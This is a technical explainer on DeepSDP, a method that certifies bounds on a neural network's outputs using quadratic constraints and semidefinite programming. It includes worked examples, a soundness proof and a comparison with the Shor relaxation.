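# DeepSDP: certifying neural network output sets with quadratic constraints and semidefinite programming

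## The question and the mathematical tools

DeepSDP is a method for proving statements about all the outputs a neural network can produce when its input varies within known limits. It belongs to neural network verification, a field that grew after researchers found that image classifiers can change their answer when the pixels change by an amount too small to see. Testing can find such failures but cannot rule them out, because there are infinitely many possible inputs. A verifier tries to rule them out with a mathematical proof. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) introduced DeepSDP in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*. It finds a proof by solving a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem defined below.

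### Networks, input sets and safe sets

A feedforward network passes its input through a fixed sequence of layers. Each hidden layer multiplies the incoming vector by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and applies a nonlinear activation function φ to every coordinate. With L hidden layers, the network f is

x⁰ = x,

xᵏ⁺¹ = φ(Wᵏxᵏ + bᵏ) for k = 0, …, L − 1,

f(x) = Wᴸxᴸ + bᴸ.

Superscripts on x, W and b indicate the layer; all other superscripts are powers. A neuron is one coordinate of a hidden layer, and its pre-activation, written s, is the input to its activation function. The usual activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns max(0, s). A ReLU neuron is active when s is positive and inactive when s is negative.

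The input set X contains every input the proof has to cover. It is usually a box, which gives each coordinate of x a lower and an upper limit, or an ellipsoid. The output set Y = f(X) contains every output the network produces for inputs in X. The safe set S contains the outputs the specification allows, and the verification question is whether Y lies inside S.

Image classification is the standard example. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, tested a network with 784 inputs (one for each pixel of a handwritten digit), hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons, and ten outputs (one score for each digit). The network chooses the digit with the highest score. If an attacker may change each pixel of a correctly classified image of a 7 by at most ε, the input set is a box of side 2ε centred on the image. The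 safe set contains the outputs for which the score of 7 is at least as high as each of the other nine scores, so it is an intersection of nine half-spaces.

Each half-space can be checked separately. For the digit 1, for example, one maximises (score of 1) − (score of 7) over the box, and the half-space condition holds exactly when the maximum is at most zero. This condition counts a tie as safe, whereas Raghunathan and colleagues require a strictly negative maximum. Verification against half-spaces therefore means computing, for each one, the maximum of a linear function of the output, cᵀf(x), over the input set.

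### Why the exact answer is hard, and what an outer bound can prove

In any region of the input space where no ReLU neuron switches between active and inactive, the whole network is an affine function. The output set is therefore made up of affine pieces and is usually not convex. One could in principle list the regions and solve a linear program in each. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper bound of order nᴸᵈ on the number of regions, for d inputs and L hidden layers of at most n neurons each. Listing them is infeasible with 784 inputs. The paper also proves that, for a fixed number of layers, every algorithm needs worst-case time that grows like n to a power proportional to d. The proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture which implies that the logical satisfiability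 problem 3SAT has no subexponential algorithm.

Older hardness results concern the search for a counterexample. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether some allowed input leads to an output in a given polyhedron, and repaired gaps in an earlier proof by Katz and colleagues. The problem stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer and a single output. Their argument shows that the difficulty lies in finding which neurons are active, because n neurons have up to 2ⁿ patterns of activity. Once the pattern is known, only a linear program remains, which is easy to solve. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves NP-completeness even for ReLU networks only four neurons wide, with convex input and target sets. These are all worst-case results, and a particular trained network on a small input box may be much easier to check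 because many of its neurons never switch between active and inactive.

DeepSDP computes a simpler set that contains Y, rather than Y itself. If this larger set lies inside S, then so does Y, which proves safety. If part of the larger set lies outside S, the result is inconclusive, because that part may consist of points that no input reaches. Similarly, an upper bound of −0.3 on the worst case proves that the true maximum is negative, but an upper bound of +0.3 does not determine its sign.

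Proving a network unsafe requires an input in X whose output falls outside S. Researchers usually search for one by gradient ascent on the score difference. Failing to find one doesn't prove the network safe, because the search can only be expected to reach a local maximum, as Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas explain in *An Introduction to Neural Network Analysis via Semidefinite Programming*. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it also proves or disproves every property it is given. DeepSDP is sound but incomplete.

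### Semidefinite programs

A symmetric matrix M is positive semidefinite, written M ⪰ 0, if vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every vector v. For a 2×2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (b, c) this means a ≥ 0, c ≥ 0 and ac ≥ b². A linear matrix inequality requires a matrix whose entries depend affinely on some unknowns to be positive semidefinite (or negative semidefinite, which is the same condition on −M). Take the matrix M with rows

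(λ, −½) and (−½, d − λ),

where λ and d are the unknowns. The condition M ⪰ 0 amounts to λ ≥ 0, d ≥ λ and λ(d − λ) ≥ ¼.

A semidefinite program minimises or maximises a linear function of the unknowns subject to linear matrix inequalities. In a feasibility problem, the task is only to determine whether any values satisfy the inequalities. In the example, the smallest d for a given λ is λ + 1/(4λ), which reaches its minimum of 1 at λ = ½.

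The average of two positive semidefinite matrices is again positive semidefinite, so the permitted values form a convex set and a solver cannot get stuck in a local optimum. Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues (1994), in *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory*, describe polynomial-time algorithms for such problems, including interior-point methods that are efficient in practice. For a network with thousands of neurons, though, the matrix has thousands of rows, and polynomial-time algorithms can still take a long time.

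### Quadratic programs and the S-procedure

A quadratically constrained quadratic program, or QCQP, optimises a quadratic function subject to quadratic equations and inequalities; linear ones count as a special case. ReLU verification fits this form exactly. Raghunathan and colleagues observed that z = max(0, s) holds if and only if

z ≥ 0, z ≥ s and z(z − s) = 0.

The equation forces z to be either 0 or s, and the two inequalities ensure that it is the larger. Quadratic constraints can also describe a box, since an input coordinate lies between its limits l and u exactly when (x − l)(u − x) ≥ 0. The reformulation so far is exact, so the problem is no easier than before. QCQPs with nonconvex constraints are NP-hard in general, and the equation z(z − s) = 0 is nonconvex.

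The S-procedure is a way to prove that some quadratic inequalities imply another. To show that p(x) ≥ 0 wherever q₁(x) ≥ 0, …, qₘ(x) ≥ 0, it suffices to find nonnegative multipliers λ₁, …, λₘ such that p(x) − λ₁q₁(x) − … − λₘqₘ(x) ≥ 0 for every x. Wherever the known inequalities hold, their weighted sum is nonnegative, and p(x) is at least as large as that sum.

The 2×2 matrix above came from such a proof. Suppose the known inequality is 1 − t² ≥ 0, so that t lies between −1 and 1, and the wanted inequality is d − t ≥ 0, with d as small as possible. The difference d − t − λ(1 − t²) equals vᵀMv for v = (t, 1). The solution λ = ½, d = 1 therefore proves t ≤ 1, the best bound there is. Written out, the proof is the identity

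1 − t = ½(1 − t²) + ½(t − 1)²,

which anyone can check by multiplying out, without trusting the solver that found λ.

The same translation works in any number of variables. A quadratic function of x has the form vᵀMv, where v is the vector x with a 1 appended, and it is nonnegative everywhere exactly when M ⪰ 0. The search for multipliers is therefore a semidefinite program. DeepSDP solves this program with a network's quadratic constraints as the known inequalities. If a constraint is an equation, its multiplier can have either sign.

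When the S-procedure uses a single known inequality that holds strictly at some point, a suitable multiplier exists whenever the implication is true. With several known inequalities, suitable multipliers may not exist even if the implication is true. This is the only source of looseness in DeepSDP for a ReLU network on a box, because the quadratic constraints describe the network and the box exactly.

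### Two yardsticks: mixed-integer search and the triangle relaxation

Measuring how loose a bound is requires the true worst case, which mixed-integer programming can compute for networks of moderate size. A mixed-integer linear program has linear constraints but requires some variables to be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, first bound each pre-activation s, so that l ≤ s ≤ u. If u ≤ 0 or l ≥ 0, the neuron never switches and is linear. Every other neuron, with output z, gets a variable a that is 0 or 1 and the constraints z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, z ≤ ua and z ≤ s − l(1 − a). Setting a = 1 forces z = s, and a = 0 forces z = 0. The solver explores the choices of a as a tree, solving a linear program at each node and discarding branches that cannot contain the optimum. The method is complete and reached networks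 with more than 100,000 ReLUs, but its running time depends heavily on how many neurons can switch. On one digit classifier, the average solve time per image was 0.08 seconds, but it rose to 56 seconds when Tjeng and colleagues computed l and u over the full range of pixel values instead of the small box around the image.

The second baseline is the triangle relaxation, which *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) used to speed up an exact search. It replaces z = max(0, s) with three linear inequalities, z ≥ 0, z ≥ s and z ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l). In the (s, z) plane, these define the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), whose lower edges are the graph of ReLU. Letting the variable a in the mixed-integer program take any value between 0 and 1 produces the same triangle. The result is a single linear program, which takes far less computation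 to solve than a tree search or a semidefinite program. Its optimum is an upper bound on the worst case.

A two-neuron example from Raghunathan and colleagues shows how the triangle relaxation can be loose. The inputs x₁ and x₂ range over [−1, 1], and the goal is to maximise z₁ + z₂, where z₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂). The true maximum is 2. Both pre-activations range over [−2, 2], so the relaxation allows each z to be as large as (s + 2)/2, where s is that neuron's pre-activation. At x = (1, 0), both pre-activations equal 1, so each z can be 1.5 and the linear program returns 3. The triangle relaxation therefore cannot prove the specification z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2.5, even though it is true. The bound is loose because the relaxation constrains each neuron's output separately, regardless of the other's value.

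Sharper linear inequalities for single neurons would not help, because the triangle is already the smallest convex set that contains the graph of ReLU between l and u. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the best neuron-by-neuron relaxation on trained classifiers. This relaxation certified only slightly larger perturbations than a less compute-intensive approximation did, and the smallest perturbations that an attack found to fool the classifiers were still 1.5 to 5 times larger than the certified ones. A stronger attack might have narrowed some of that gap, but comparisons with exact mixed-integer results also suggested that the relaxation was loose. This limit does not apply to semidefinite relaxations, because they constrain neurons jointly.

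Both comparison methods are closely related to techniques used in today's leading tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list α,β-CROWN as the winner. It passes linear bounds from layer to layer on a graphics processor. When those bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases, and for smaller networks it also uses a mixed-integer program.

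### Where the two semidefinite methods came from

Linear matrix inequalities appeared in control theory long before computers could solve them. Boyd and colleagues trace them to about 1890, when Lyapunov showed that the system dx/dt = Ax is stable if and only if some positive definite matrix P makes AᵀP + PA negative definite. In the 1940s Lur'e, Postnikov and others in the Soviet Union studied control systems with a nonlinear actuator. They checked the resulting conditions by hand, so they could only handle systems of second or third order. In 1988 Nesterov and Nemirovskii developed general interior-point methods for solving such inequalities.

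Quadratic constraints became a standard tool in robust control, which deals with imperfectly known systems. The engineer replaces a nonlinear or uncertain component with a quadratic inequality that all its input-output pairs satisfy, then proves stability for every component that satisfies the inequality. Fazlyab and colleagues treated activation functions in this way. They compared a network to a discrete-time system, with the layers as time steps and the same nonlinearity at every step. This comparison suggests constraints that link any two neurons in the network. The graph of ReLU never has a slope below 0 or above 1, so the difference between two neurons' outputs must lie between zero and the difference between their pre-activations. Other common activation functions, such as tanh and the sigmoid, obey the same slope limits, so the method also applies to them.

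Raghunathan and colleagues had published their own semidefinite method some months earlier, in November 2018. They came to it from optimisation, writing ReLU verification as a QCQP and then lifting it, which means replacing products of variables with entries of a larger matrix. Fazlyab and colleagues named this as the closest work to theirs and took their three ReLU constraints from it. They added constraints linking neurons and reported tighter bounds than the lifted relaxation, especially on deeper networks. The two methods start from nearly the same quadratic constraints, so it is not obvious how much of the difference comes from the added links and how much from how each method uses the shared constraints.

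## The DeepSDP certificate and why it is sound

DeepSDP must find multipliers for the S-procedure to certify a safety property. The proof for a single-neuron network fits on one line.

### A proof for one neuron

Let y = max(0, x), where x lies between −5 and 1, so the true maximum of y is 1. DeepSDP uses these facts about x and y:

(x + 5)(1 − x) ≥ 0,

y(y − x) = 0,

y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x.

Give the interval constraint the multiplier 1/8, the equation the multiplier 1/2 and the two linear inequalities the multiplier 0. Then

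9/8 − y − (x + 5)(1 − x)/8 + y(y − x)/2 = (y − x/2 − 1)²/2

for all real numbers x and y, as one can check by multiplying out. If x is in the interval and y = max(0, x), then (x + 5)(1 − x) is nonnegative and y(y − x) is zero. The right-hand side is a square, so 9/8 − y cannot be negative. This proves y ≤ 9/8 = 1.125, and therefore also y ≤ 1.2.

The statement y ≤ 1.1 is true as well, but no choice of multipliers proves it. A proof of y ≤ d needs

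d − y − γ(x + 5)(1 − x) + λy(y − x) − ν(y − x) − ηy ≥ 0 for all real x and y,

where γ, ν and η are nonnegative and λ can have either sign. At the point (2, 2) this inequality becomes d ≥ 2 − 7γ + 2η, and at (−2, 0) it becomes d ≥ 9γ + 2ν. If γ is at most 1/8, the condition at (2, 2) forces d ≥ 9/8. If γ is at least 1/8, the condition at (−2, 0) forces the same. So 9/8 is the best bound these constraints can give.

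The point (2, 2) lies on the graph of ReLU but outside the interval, so it has no bearing on the original question. The S-procedure still requires the inequality to hold there. Raising γ helps at (2, 2), where the interval term is −7, but hurts at (−2, 0), the middle of the interval, where the term reaches its maximum of 9. On a shorter interval the conflict disappears. For x between −3 and 1, the identity

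1 − y = (x + 3)(1 − x)/4 − y(y − x) + (y − (x + 1)/2)²

proves the exact bound y ≤ 1. The triangle relaxation gives the exact value on both intervals, because the highest corner of its triangle is (1, 1). A semidefinite bound is therefore not automatically tighter than a linear one. It depends on which constraints go into the program.

### Encoding the input set

For larger networks it is easier to write the constraints as matrices. A symmetric matrix P encodes the input set X if (x, 1)ᵀP(x, 1) ≥ 0 for every x in X, where (x, 1) is the column vector x with a 1 appended. For a box with limits lᵢ and uᵢ, multiplying each inequality (xᵢ − lᵢ)(uᵢ − xᵢ) ≥ 0 by 2γᵢ, with γᵢ ≥ 0, and adding them up gives the matrix P with rows

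(−2Γ, Γ(l + u)) and ((l + u)ᵀΓ, −2lᵀΓu),

where Γ is the diagonal matrix of the γᵢ. The factor 2 avoids fractions and appears in all the matrices below, so it cancels. The solver chooses the γᵢ, one for each input coordinate, together with all the other multipliers.

An ellipsoid needs only one multiplier. If X contains the points with ‖Ax + b‖ ≤ 1, where ‖·‖ is the Euclidean norm, then μ(1 − ‖Ax + b‖²) ≥ 0 for any μ ≥ 0, and P is μ times the matrix with rows

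(−AᵀA, −Aᵀb) and (−bᵀA, 1 − bᵀb).

For a general polytope Hx ≤ h, Fazlyab and colleagues multiply the linear inequalities in pairs, since two nonpositive numbers have a nonnegative product. The resulting quadratic inequalities describe the polytope exactly, provided no point violates all the linear inequalities at once. A polytope with m faces has m(m − 1)/2 pairs, each with its own multiplier.

### Encoding ReLU and coupling the neurons

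Let sᵢ be the pre-activation of neuron i and zᵢ its output. DeepSDP assigns a multiplier λᵢ of either sign to the equation zᵢ(zᵢ − sᵢ) = 0, a multiplier νᵢ ≥ 0 to the inequality zᵢ ≥ sᵢ, and a multiplier ηᵢ ≥ 0 to the inequality zᵢ ≥ 0. Each constraint involves only one neuron.

The coupling constraint links two neurons. It follows from the limits on the slope of the activation function, which give

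0 ≤ (zᵢ − zⱼ)/(sᵢ − sⱼ) ≤ 1

whenever sᵢ and sⱼ differ. If sᵢ is the larger, then zᵢ − zⱼ is nonnegative and at most sᵢ − sⱼ, so both factors in the following product are nonnegative:

(zᵢ − zⱼ)((sᵢ − sⱼ) − (zᵢ − zⱼ)) ≥ 0.

If sⱼ is larger, both factors are nonpositive, so the product is still nonnegative. If sᵢ = sⱼ, the outputs are also equal and the product is zero. The two neurons can be in different layers, as long as they have the same activation function.

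To collect all these constraints in one matrix, let s and z be the vectors of all pre-activations and outputs in the network, Λ the diagonal matrix of the λᵢ, and eᵢ the i-th unit vector. Each pair i < j gets a multiplier λᵢⱼ ≥ 0, and T is the sum of λᵢⱼ(eᵢ − eⱼ)(eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀ over all pairs. The matrix Q then has the rows

(0, Λ + T, −ν),

(Λ + T, −2(Λ + T), ν + η),

(−νᵀ, (ν + η)ᵀ, 0).

Multiplying out (s, z, 1)ᵀQ(s, z, 1) gives twice the sum of

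- −λᵢzᵢ(zᵢ − sᵢ) + νᵢ(zᵢ − sᵢ) + ηᵢzᵢ over all neurons, and
- λᵢⱼ(zᵢ − zⱼ)((sᵢ − sⱼ) − (zᵢ − zⱼ)) over all pairs.

Every term is zero or positive when z is the true output for s, so (s, z, 1)ᵀQ(s, z, 1) ≥ 0.

This is the form in Lemma 3 of the DeepSDP paper. Lemma 4, which adapts Q to known activation bounds, has −2T in the middle instead of −2(Λ + T). That appears to be a misprint, because the derivation produces the term −2λᵢzᵢ² for each neuron. The difference matters in code because, without that term, λᵢ multiplies 2sᵢzᵢ, which equals 2zᵢ² and is usually positive, so a negative λᵢ would put a false inequality into the proof. *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019), a companion paper by the same group, includes the λᵢ in the definition of T, so −2T is correct there.

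The literature also disagrees about whether the coupling constraint is valid. In a footnote, Xue, Lindemann and Alur (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification*, state that only a diagonal matrix is valid in place of Λ + T, which would rule out coupling, and they cite a counterexample from another paper. For ReLU, though, a short calculation settles the matter. Because zᵢ(zᵢ − sᵢ) = 0 for every neuron, the left side of the coupling constraint equals

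zᵢ(zⱼ − sⱼ) + zⱼ(zᵢ − sᵢ),

and all four factors are nonnegative. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, prove the validity of a wider class of constraints that includes this one.

Coupling fails in the related problem of bounding how much a network's output changes between two inputs, where the constraints apply to changes in s and z. Suppose neuron i's pre-activation rises from 0 to 1 while neuron j's rises from −1 to 0. Both pre-activations change by 1, but the outputs change by 1 and 0, so the coupling expression is (1 − 0)((1 − 1) − (1 − 0)) = −1. DeepSDP applies its constraints to one input at a time, so this example does not affect it.

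DeepSDP's list of constraints is incomplete. Vahedi Noori and colleagues characterise every quadratic form in s and z that is nonnegative for n ReLU neurons, using 2ⁿ conditions, one for each sign pattern of the pre-activations. Each condition requires a matrix M to be copositive, meaning that vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every vector v without negative entries. They replace copositivity with a stronger condition that a semidefinite solver can handle. They also show that both ReLU and the function min(0, s) satisfy even the complete set of constraints, because a quadratic form has the same value at (s, z) and (−s, −z). DeepSDP avoids this ambiguity because the constant in its vector (s, z, 1) lets it include the linear inequality z ≥ 0, which min(0, s) violates.

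### The matrix inequality and the soundness proof

The specification is a half-space, cᵀf(x) ≤ d. Its matrix, which Fazlyab and colleagues also call S, has the rows

(0, 0, 0), (0, 0, c) and (0, cᵀ, −2d).

For this matrix, (x, f(x), 1)ᵀS(x, f(x), 1) equals 2(cᵀf(x) − d), so the specification holds when this value is at most zero. The vector includes x because some specifications relate the output to the input. Xue and colleagues give the example ‖f(x)‖ ≤ κ‖x‖, which limits how much the network can amplify its input.

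The matrices P, Q and S act on different vectors, so DeepSDP has to rewrite them before adding them. Let v = (x⁰, x¹, …, xᴸ, 1) contain the input, the outputs of all hidden layers and a final 1. Each layer's pre-activations are an affine function of the layer before, so (x, 1), (s, z, 1) and (x, f(x), 1) are all linear functions of v. Call the matrices of these functions G_in, G_mid and G_out:

G_in v = (x, 1),

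G_mid v = (s, z, 1),

G_out v = (x, f(x), 1).

G_mid contains the weights and biases of the hidden layers, and G_out contains those of the output layer. Now define

M_in(P) = G_inᵀ P G_in,

M_mid(Q) = G_midᵀ Q G_mid,

M_out(S) = G_outᵀ S G_out.

DeepSDP looks for multipliers such that

M_in(P) + M_mid(Q) + M_out(S) ⪯ 0,

where ⪯ 0 means that the matrix is negative semidefinite. The entries are affine in the multipliers, so this is a linear matrix inequality.

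Theorem 2 of the DeepSDP paper states that if such multipliers exist, then cᵀf(x) ≤ d for every x in X. (Theorem 1 is the special case of one hidden layer.) To prove it, take any x in X, run the network on x and let v contain the resulting activations. Multiplying the matrix inequality by vᵀ on the left and v on the right gives

vᵀM_in(P)v + vᵀM_mid(Q)v + vᵀM_out(S)v ≤ 0.

The M_in term equals (x, 1)ᵀP(x, 1), which is nonnegative because x is in X. The M_mid term equals (s, z, 1)ᵀQ(s, z, 1), which is nonnegative because the activations come from the network. The M_out term therefore cannot be positive. It equals 2(cᵀf(x) − d), so cᵀf(x) ≤ d.

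In the one-neuron example, v = (x, y, 1), and the sum of the three matrices has the rows

(−1/4, 1/2, −1/2),

(1/2, −1, 1),

(−1/2, 1, −1).

This matrix equals −wwᵀ for w = (−1/2, 1, −1), so it is negative semidefinite, and vᵀMv = −(y − x/2 − 1)².

DeepSDP describes a box with products rather than with the linear inequalities x ≥ −5 and x ≤ 1 because those would make the top left entry 0 instead of −1/4. A negative semidefinite matrix with a zero on its diagonal has only zeros in that row, so λ, the next entry, would also have to be 0. That would remove the equation y(y − x) = 0. The remaining constraints give no upper limit on y, so the program would have no solution.

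The proof works for any multipliers that satisfy the matrix inequality, so the solver does not have to find the best ones. However, the proof assumes that the inequality holds exactly, and a solver returns rounded numbers.

The matrix has one row for each input and each hidden neuron, plus one extra row, so the digit classifier with 784 inputs and 350 hidden neurons needs 1,135 rows. The input box uses 784 multipliers and the single-neuron constraints use 1,050, but coupling every pair of neurons adds another 61,075.

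### Using bounds on the activations

Interval arithmetic, run before the semidefinite program, can show with little computation that some neurons never switch between active and inactive. It computes the largest possible value of a pre-activation by setting each incoming value to its upper limit where the weight is positive and to its lower limit where the weight is negative. The opposite choice gives the smallest value. Applying ReLU to both numbers gives limits on the neuron's output, which become the incoming limits for the next layer.

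If a neuron is always active, the inequality zᵢ ≥ sᵢ holds with equality, so νᵢ can have either sign. If a neuron is always inactive, zᵢ = 0 and ηᵢ can have either sign. The coupling expression is zero for two neurons that are both always active or both always inactive, so their λᵢⱼ can also have either sign. The solver then has more multiplier values to choose from, which cannot make the bound worse.

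One can also remove such neurons from the program. In *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026) delete every neuron that is always inactive and replace ReLU with the identity in every neuron that is always active. Only the neurons that can switch still need quadratic constraints, and the matrix becomes smaller.

The limits are also useful for neurons that do switch, because they supply additional quadratic constraints. In the one-neuron example, interval arithmetic gives 0 ≤ y ≤ 1, and hence y(1 − y) ≥ 0. The identity

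1 − y = y(1 − y) + (1 − y)²

then proves the exact bound y ≤ 1. The value 9/8 is thus the best bound only for a program without output limits. The DeepSDP paper lists such limits among its optional constraints.

In their tutorial, Fazlyab and colleagues obtain the same improvement by describing ReLU differently. For a neuron with l ≤ s ≤ u and l < 0 < u, let t = u(s − l)/(u − l) be the height of the triangle's upper edge at s. They use the constraints

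z(z − s) = 0, z(z − t) ≤ 0 and (z − s)(z − t) ≤ 0.

These describe the graph of ReLU between l and u exactly, just as the original constraints do when combined with the limits on s. In the one-neuron example t = (x + 5)/6, and

1 − y = (6/5)y(t − y) + (1/5)y(y − x) + (1 − y)²

again proves y ≤ 1. Two exact descriptions of the same graph can therefore give different bounds, because the S-procedure can only add up the inequalities it starts with.

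In deeper networks these additions help less, because interval arithmetic ignores how the neurons' values are related. In the earlier two-neuron example, it bounds z₁ + z₂ by 4, although the true maximum is 2. Khalife and colleagues get tighter bounds by applying the semidefinite method to each hidden layer in turn, enclosing the layer's outputs in a polytope and then using linear programs to bound the next layer's pre-activations. Each face of each polytope requires its own semidefinite program, so the tighter bounds can require far more computation than the final verification step.

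### Computing an enclosing polytope or ellipsoid

So far d has been fixed. The matrix inequality stays linear if d is a variable, because d appears only as −2d in the bottom right corner. Minimising d then gives the smallest upper bound on cᵀf(x) provable with the chosen constraints.

Repeating this for several directions c₁, …, cₘ produces bounds d₁, …, dₘ, and the polytope of all y with cᵢᵀy ≤ dᵢ contains the output set. Each facet requires its own program and multipliers. For a network with two outputs, the directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) give an enclosing rectangle, and more directions cut off its corners. The user has to choose the directions in advance because, if c were unknown and subject to a normalisation such as ‖c‖ = 1, its product with the network's output would not fit the same linear form.

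The digit classifier needs nine programs per image. The tutorial describes a test that needs less computation, with only a single program. The test first finds the largest ellipsoid that is centred on the network's output for the unperturbed image and fits inside the safe polytope. It then checks whether all outputs for the perturbed images lie in that ellipsoid. This is stricter than necessary, since the test fails if an output lies inside the safe polytope but outside the ellipsoid.

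DeepSDP can also search for the ellipsoid itself. Consider the ellipsoid of outputs y with ‖Ay + b‖ ≤ 1, where A is an unknown symmetric positive definite matrix and b an unknown vector. Its matrix S, acting on (f(x), 1), has the rows

(A², Ab) and (bᵀA, bᵀb − 1).

These entries are quadratic in A and b, so the matrix inequality is no longer linear. Fazlyab and colleagues restore linearity with a standard device, the Schur complement. They write M_out(S) as FFᵀ − eeᵀ, where e is the unit vector that selects the final 1 of v. The matrix F is affine in A and b, and Fᵀv = Af(x) + b. With N = M_in(P) + M_mid(Q) − eeᵀ, the condition N + FFᵀ ⪯ 0 is equivalent to the requirement that the larger matrix with rows

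(N, F) and (Fᵀ, −I)

be negative semidefinite. To see this, multiply the larger matrix on both sides by a vector (v, w), which gives vᵀNv + 2vᵀFw − wᵀw. For fixed v this is largest at w = Fᵀv, where it equals vᵀ(N + FFᵀ)v. The larger matrix contains no products of unknowns. The volume of the ellipsoid is proportional to 1/det A, so minimising −log det A, a convex function, gives the smallest ellipsoid that the constraints can certify.

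The companion paper uses these ellipsoids for random inputs. If an ellipsoid contains the random input with probability at least p, then any set that contains the network's outputs for every point in the ellipsoid contains the random output with probability at least p. For a Gaussian input with two coordinates and p = 0.95, the ellipsoid consists of the points with (x − m)ᵀC⁻¹(x − m) ≤ 5.99, where m is the mean and C the covariance matrix. If only the mean and covariance are known, Chebyshev's inequality gives a limit of 40 instead of 5.99, so the certificate has to cover a much larger input set.

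### Other activation functions

Quadratic constraints can describe tanh only approximately, because its graph is a smooth curve that does not follow the boundary of any region between two straight lines. DeepSDP encloses it between lines through the origin. If s ranges from l to u with l < 0 < u, then z = tanh(s) satisfies

(z − αs)(z − s) ≤ 0, where α is the smaller of tanh(l)/l and tanh(u)/u.

For s between −2 and 1, for example, α is tanh(2)/2, or about 0.48. One can also add the limits −1 ≤ z ≤ 1 and the coupling constraints, since the slope of tanh also lies between 0 and 1. The constraint with α is an inequality, so its multiplier must be nonnegative. The soundness proof still holds, because it only requires that the network's actual activations satisfy the constraints. But the constraints also allow points that are not on the curve, which adds another source of looseness to the bound.

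Khalife and colleagues reduce this looseness by fitting quadratic inequalities to sample points on and around the curve. Fitting to samples doesn't guarantee that an inequality holds everywhere, so they prove each one separately. They divide the range from −20 to 20 into pieces, approximate tanh on each piece by a polynomial with a known error limit, and prove that the inequality holds for every curve within that error. This gives eight fitted constraints in addition to 1 − z² ≥ 0.

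They tested these constraints on random tanh networks of 27 sizes, with 100 networks of each size. Using only z(s − z) ≥ 0 and 1 − z² ≥ 0 instead made the output intervals 38.7% to 94.8% wider on average, depending on the network size. This comparison probably overstates the advantage over DeepSDP at its best, because the simpler set included neither coupling constraints nor a value of α adapted to each neuron's range. The fitted constraints also required more computation, with nine multipliers per neuron instead of two. For networks with 40 inputs and six hidden layers of 64 neurons, they took 378 seconds on average, compared with 17.6 seconds for the simpler set.

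## The Shor relaxation of the same question

DeepSDP proves a bound by adding up constraints, while the method of Raghunathan and colleagues enlarges the set of activation values a network can produce so that maximising over it becomes a semidefinite program. In *(DNN)^2*, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) trace the general technique to a 1987 paper by Shor and call Raghunathan and colleagues' version the canonical semidefinite relaxation for ReLU networks.

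### From a quadratic program to a lifted matrix

For a network with d inputs x₁, …, x_d and one hidden layer of m neurons with outputs z₁, …, zₘ, the task is to maximise Σ cᵢzᵢ. The output layer can be left out because it only changes the weights cᵢ and adds a constant. The pre-activations are sᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ. The QCQP has the constraints zᵢ ≥ 0, zᵢ ≥ sᵢ and zᵢ² = zᵢsᵢ for each neuron, and xⱼ² ≤ (lⱼ + uⱼ)xⱼ − lⱼuⱼ for each input.

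Every term here is a constant, a variable or a product of two variables. The vector v = (1, x, z), with the 1 now in first place, therefore produces all of them in the matrix vvᵀ. For one input and one neuron, this matrix has the rows

(1, x, z), (x, x², xz) and (z, xz, z²).

Now replace vvᵀ with an unknown symmetric matrix V. Write V[xz] for the entry in the place of xz, V[x] for the entry in the place of x, and so on. The constraints become linear in the entries of V:

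V[zᵢ] ≥ 0,

V[zᵢ] ≥ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ V[xⱼ] + bᵢ,

V[zᵢzᵢ] = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ V[xⱼzᵢ] + bᵢ V[zᵢ],

V[xⱼxⱼ] ≤ (lⱼ + uⱼ) V[xⱼ] − lⱼuⱼ,

V[1] = 1.

A symmetric matrix V with V[1] = 1 has the form vvᵀ exactly when it is positive semidefinite and has rank one. Adding both conditions would give back the original problem. Only the rank condition is nonconvex, because the average of two rank-one matrices usually has rank two. The Shor relaxation drops the rank condition, keeps V ⪰ 0, and maximises Σ cᵢ V[zᵢ].

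Each permitted input, together with the activations it causes, gives a matrix vvᵀ that satisfies all the constraints, so the maximum is at least the true worst case. This guarantee holds only for the maximum, so a single feasible V proves nothing about the network, whereas any multipliers that satisfy DeepSDP's matrix inequality are a proof.

For the digit classifier, V is as large as DeepSDP's matrix. The QCQP has 1,134 variables, while V has 644,680 independent entries.

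### One neuron again

Let z = max(0, x) with x between −5 and 1, the example for which DeepSDP's basic constraints gave 9/8. The relaxation maximises V[z] subject to V ⪰ 0, V[1] = 1 and

V[z] ≥ 0, V[z] ≥ V[x], V[zz] = V[xz], V[xx] ≤ 5 − 4V[x].

The matrix with rows

(1, 1/4, 9/8),

(1/4, 4, 9/4),

(9/8, 9/4, 9/4)

satisfies all of them, and its value is V[z] = 9/8. Its third row equals the first plus half the second, so its rank is two and it does not come from any single input.

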